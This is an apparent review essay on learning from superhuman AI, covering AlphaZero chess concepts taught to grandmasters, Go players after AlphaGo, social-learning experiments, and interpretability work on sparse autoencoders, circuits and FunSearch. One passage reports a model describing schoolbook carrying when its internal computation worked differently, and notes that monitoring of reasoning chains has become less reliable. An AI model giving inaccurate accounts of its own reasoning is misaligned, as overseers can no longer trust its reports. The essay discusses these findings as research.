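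The researchers wanted ideas that AlphaZero had learned late, so they looked only at positions where two versions of it, 75 rating points apart, disagreed about the best move. They then tested whether each concept could be taught to an earlier version that rarely chose the right move in positions involving that concept. They trained this version on some of those positions and tested it on others. The test removed 97.6% of the concepts. With those that passed, the earlier version improved much more than a copy trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games.

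To test for novelty, they tried to rebuild each remaining concept vector v from patterns in AlphaZero's games and then from patterns in grandmasters' games. They kept a concept only if AlphaZero's games always gave the closer match, which removed another 27.1%. Fewer than 2% of the original concepts survived both filters. Because the test relies on what grandmasters have played, an idea that grandmasters know but seldom use could pass as new.

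The four grandmasters were all current or former world champions. Each tried to solve puzzles based on three or four concepts, studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's continuations, and then tried new puzzles on the same concepts. The researchers never named or described the concepts to them. In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop to the natural square e3. AlphaZero moved it to g5 first, which provoked Black into advancing a pawn to h6, and then retreated to e3. The pawn move exposed Black's king, so several moves later White can give up its queen for a knight and a bishop and still stand better, whereas the same sacrifice loses without the pawn on h6.

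| Grandmaster | Solved before the lesson | Solved after the lesson |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All four | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

Scores rose on eight of the thirteen concepts, fell on two and stayed the same on three. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. That error seems too small, because changes of whole puzzles in this pattern would give a standard error of at least 0.3. The gain still looks real, but the estimate is less precise than the paper suggests.

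It is much less clear what the grandmasters learned. The AI student was compared with a copy that studied random positions, but no group of grandmasters did the same, so we cannot calculate an explanatory effect for them. They may have learned the particular concepts, learned only that the answers in this experiment tended to be quiet, surprising moves, or become more familiar with AlphaZero's style in general. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that priming is possible, but think players at this level are less susceptible to it because they already look for such moves. The second set of puzzles could also have been easier by chance, since each test had only about four puzzles per concept.

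*Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025) describes a better way to test simpler chess lessons. One group sees only the recommended moves, another also gets placebo explanations, and a third gets explanations it can use. There are too few world champions to divide into groups, but a study could compare other grandmasters who take the AlphaZero lessons with a group that studies random AlphaZero positions.

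Even if the lessons worked as intended, they did not produce a readable statement of any concept. Schut and colleagues describe one concept as roughly "dynamic piece maneuvers that span the chess board", but a player could not work out what to do from that description. The grandmasters had to work out for themselves what the examples had in common.

### Go players after AlphaGo

A much larger group of experts had already been learning from a machine. In March 2016 another DeepMind program, AlphaGo, beat Lee Sedol, a former world champion at Go, and programs of similar strength became available to players in 2017. *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) examined 5.8 million moves that professionals had made since 1950. It used a strong program, KataGo, to compare each move with the best one available. If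 the best move gave a 55% chance of winning and the player's move gave 52%, the player's move scored 100 minus the difference, or 97.

Average quality hardly changed for 66 years and then rose sharply. Shin and colleagues also identified the first move in each game that produced a sequence not found in earlier recorded games. After the strong programs arrived, these novel moves improved by about 1.1 points and other moves by 0.6. Novel moves had been clearly worse than the rest but became almost as good.

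Professionals are unlikely to have improved only by memorising the programs' moves. Quality also rose among the 60% of moves that differed from KataGo's first choice, among moves made just after an opponent had departed from the program's line, and between moves 21 and 50, when nearly every game has reached a position that nobody has seen before. The first of these results is weaker evidence, because players could have memorised a program's second choice.

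The best evidence that the programs caused the improvement, rather than something else such as better training methods, comes from players who could not use them. According to *Computers and chess masters*, Go players serving in the Korean army had no access to the programs and did not improve significantly, while their peers with access did. The overall gain, according to the same review, was about two percentage points in less than two years, and younger players gained more. In *How Does Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*, Choi, Kang and colleagues (2023) studied 749,190 moves and found the largest improvement early in the game, when uncertainty is greatest.

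Players may need to see more than a superhuman program's moves to learn from it. *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making* (2020) found no meaningful improvement when players could observe only the AI's moves, but found improvement when they could also observe its reasoning process. Thompson's table gave Walter Browne moves without reasons, whereas a modern Go program lets a player try an alternative and see how the evaluation changes. This helps players form and test their own explanations, though the program doesn't provide one in words.

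*Learning to Play* (2026) says AlphaGo met only Michie's weak criterion, because it improved without explaining what it had learned. That describes the program fairly, but Go professionals seem to have improved their own play by learning from systems that never met the strong criterion. Such improvement in human performance is what the ultra-strong criterion requires. People can evidently learn from an opaque model if they are expert enough, can query it freely and have years to practise.

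In *The dual edges of AI*, Choi, Kang and colleagues (2025) concluded from professional games that AI had advanced knowledge but reduced diversity. This need not contradict the rise in novelty that Shin and colleagues found, because players can all abandon the old openings for much the same new ones.

### A controlled test of learning from a machine

*Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture* (Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues, 2026) included a control group, which the studies of champions lacked. The 1,155 participants made ten moves through a network whose links were each worth between −50 and +400 points. The best strategy, which people tend not to try, was to accept losses early to reach the links worth 400. A learning program found this strategy in under five minutes of training on 1,000 networks.

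The researchers formed 30 populations, each with five generations of eight players. In half of the populations, three of the eight players in the first generation were machines, and all other players were human. People in later generations chose a player from the previous generation, watched and copied that player's moves, and then tried the same network themselves. They could see the players' scores but not which players were machines.

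Only one of the 600 people in the all-human populations discovered the best strategy. In nine of the fifteen mixed populations, some people in every generation learned it, even long after the machines had gone. The mixed populations led by about 405 points in the first generation of learners and 229 in the last. When asked to describe their approach, 30% to 50% of the people in the mixed populations mentioned accepting losses, so many of them could state the idea as well as use it.

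This is stronger evidence of learning than the grandmaster study, because people were randomly assigned to the two kinds of population. But the strategy was far easier. Brinkmann and colleagues designed the task so that its best strategy fit into one sentence, and people could see from the scores whom to copy. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* describes an earlier experiment in which the benefit of an algorithm's solutions did not last.

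### Features and circuits in trained networks

In these studies people learned from moves and evaluations, without an explanation of the machine's internal workings. Researchers who study large language models usually want such an explanation, preferably in words. One approach is to examine the internal parts of a trained network.

Single neurons are a poor place to start, because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. In 2022 researchers at Anthropic argued that a network can hold more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept a pattern across many of them. A sparse autoencoder, a second network trained on the activations of the first, tries to recover these patterns. It rebuilds a list of activations x as a sum:

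x ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

Each d is a fixed pattern, called a feature, and each f is the strength of that feature in the current text. Training minimises the squared error in reconstructing x plus a penalty, λ(f₁ + f₂ + …), which favours using only a few features at a time.

The penalty can make the autoencoder's features misleading. Suppose a layer has two neurons and the network represents French as (1, 0) and legal language as (0, 1). A French contract then gives (1, 1). If recipes point in that same direction, the autoencoder can rebuild the contract from one feature instead of two, and the penalty favours this. A reader who saw the recipe feature would wrongly conclude that the network had recognised a recipe.

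In *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic extracted up to 34 million features from one layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. One feature responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in photographs. When the researchers set it to a very high value, the model generated text identifying itself as the bridge. The collection was still incomplete. The model could list all the London boroughs, but the researchers found features for only about 60% of them.

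Labels for features need checking because they usually come from reading the passages that activate a feature most strongly. In a common test, similar to forward simulation, a reader (often another language model) sees only the label and predicts where the feature will be active in new text. Researchers then compare the prediction with the real activations. Bills and colleagues at OpenAI tested labels for single neurons this way in 2023, and just over 1,000 of 307,200 labels scored at least 0.8 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. Researchers can also change a feature's strength, as Templeton's group did with the bridge, and see whether the output changes as the label implies.

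A circuit shows how features combine to produce an answer. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to name the capital of the state containing Dallas. They traced a path from features for Dallas to features for Texas and on to the answer, Austin. When they replaced the Texas features with those for California, the answer changed to Sacramento, which is good evidence that the model used the state as an intermediate step.

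The same paper shows why asking a model how it reached an answer is no substitute for examining its internal computation. The model added 36 and 59 by combining two paths, one that estimated the sum and another that worked out its last digit. When asked how it had done the sum, it described carrying the one, the method taught in schools. Many newer models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, but OpenAI reported in September 2026 that monitoring these chains had become less reliable.

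Lindsey and colleagues obtained a satisfying account for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even their successful accounts left out part of the computation. Each circuit also describes only one prompt, so it is closer to LIME's account of a single case than to a rule that covers the whole model.

Other results from 2025 raise doubts about the features. Heap and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on language models with random weights, and the features got interpretability scores similar to those from trained models. Such scores can therefore reflect patterns in the text rather than anything a network has learned, much as some saliency maps traced edges whether or not the classifier had been trained. When researchers at Google DeepMind tried to use features to detect harmful requests, a simple weighted sum of the activations did better, especially on kinds of request that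 were not in the training data. The team then gave sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

These studies checked whether a label fits a feature and whether changing the feature has the expected effect. Both checks test whether an account is faithful to the model, but a faithful account may still be too long or too unfamiliar for anyone to use. None of the studies tested whether people who had studied a set of features or a circuit could predict the model's answers to new prompts.

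### Networks trained to have few connections

Another approach is to simplify the network before anyone tries to read it. In an ordinary "dense" language model, almost every neuron connects to many others. OpenAI's *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) describes small language models trained with most of their weights forced to zero, so that each neuron has only a few connections.

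The researchers gave the models simple programming tasks, such as closing quoted text with the right mark. For each task, they removed as much of the network as they could while keeping its performance, and called what remained the circuit. A programmer can follow the circuit for the quotation task from start to finish. One neuron detects that a quotation has opened, and another records whether the mark is single or double. A later part of the network uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies its type to the end of the quotation.

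On average, the circuits were about sixteen times smaller than those in dense models that predicted text about equally well. When the researchers instead disabled the circuit and left everything else intact, performance fell severely. The circuit was therefore both sufficient and necessary for the task, a test that many post-hoc explanations have never passed.

*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the non-zero weights in sparse models can be explained individually, which is not true of the dense models it examined. In a dense network, one weight can play a different role in each of many circuits.

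These results cover a few simple behaviours of small models. Sparse models are also much less efficient than dense ones, and the OpenAI researchers had not managed to keep them readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights, far fewer than commercial systems have. The researchers suggest connecting sparse and dense models with "bridges", which convert the activations of each into those of the other. A readable sparse model might then help explain an existing dense one, but the explanation would be only as faithful as the conversion.

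The OpenAI paper measures interpretability mainly by circuit size, as Craven and Shavlik did by the size of their trees. A circuit sixteen times smaller is surely easier to study than the original. An experiment with readers would be needed to find out whether a programmer who studied it could predict the model's mistakes.

### Programs that people can inspect

Researchers can also leave the network opaque and use it to produce something readable. In FunSearch, which Romera-Paredes and colleagues at Google DeepMind described in *Nature* in 2024, a language model proposes changes to a short program, and a separate evaluator runs and scores each version. The better programs become the starting points for further changes.

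One of the problems FunSearch worked on was finding large cap sets. In a grid where every coordinate has three possible values, a cap set is a collection of points with no three in a line, and mathematicians want the largest one. In eight dimensions the grid has 3⁸ = 6,561 points. FunSearch had to write only the function that assigns each point a priority. A fixed routine then considered the points in order of priority and added each one that did not complete a line. This produced a cap set of 512 points, up from the previous record of 496.

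While reading a program for a related kind of set with twelve coordinates, the researchers noticed that the coordinates fell into four groups of three, and that rotating the values within any group left the set unchanged. They then searched for larger sets with the same symmetry, which raised the known lower limit on the growth rate of cap sets from 2.2180 to 2.2202 per added dimension. The symmetry would have been much harder to see in a list of the points alone.

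AlphaEvolve, a successor from 2025, can change longer programs. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes the same two parts, a language model that varies the programs and an evaluator that the user normally supplies. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) says that the system keeps only correct programs with high scores. It also uses measures such as program length to keep the collection varied. The procedure rewards a program for being easy to read only if the user builds that into the score.

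Readability has affected what people choose to use. To assign jobs to computers in its data centres, Google chose a short rule from AlphaEvolve over one from a neural network trained by reinforcement learning. AlphaEvolve's rule performed better, and engineers could also read it, debug it and predict what it would do.

The program is the whole solution, so the explanation and the model are the same thing. The language model that proposed it remains as opaque as before. The method also needs a problem whose solutions can be scored automatically, and writing the scoring function can be the hardest part. In *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), subject experts spent many months working out what they wanted and which constraints and rewards would lead AlphaEvolve to valid answers.

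The cap-set researchers, like Sammut and Michie with their satellite rule, were a few experts who read something a machine had produced and used an idea from it elsewhere. The case is encouraging, but the cap-set researchers had designed the search and knew the problem well. Comparing mathematicians who study the code with others who see only its output would show how much being able to read the code helps.

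### Judging an AI scientist by its students

Machine-made discoveries are becoming common enough for their comprehensibility to matter outside games and mathematics. King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, uses the term "AI scientist" for a system that forms hypotheses, designs and carries out experiments, and revises its beliefs based on the results. He calls for rigorous evaluation of such systems. Michie's ultra-strong criterion suggests testing whether scientists perform better after a system has taught them what it found.

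Some of the most successful scientific programs would have difficulty with this test. King notes that the database for AlphaFold, DeepMind's protein program, has predicted structures for more than 200 million proteins. But Brinkmann and colleagues observe that AlphaFold's discoveries have not yet given people new intuitions about how proteins fold. King's own robot scientist, Adam, which studied yeast genes, had an advantage because it represented its competing hypotheses in logic.

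Researchers could measure how much a system's explanations have taught scientists by asking them to predict the results of new experiments without its help. The grandmasters' answers counted as correct when they matched AlphaZero's, but the scientists' predictions could be checked against the experimental results. A system that taught them a persuasive mistake would therefore lower their scores.
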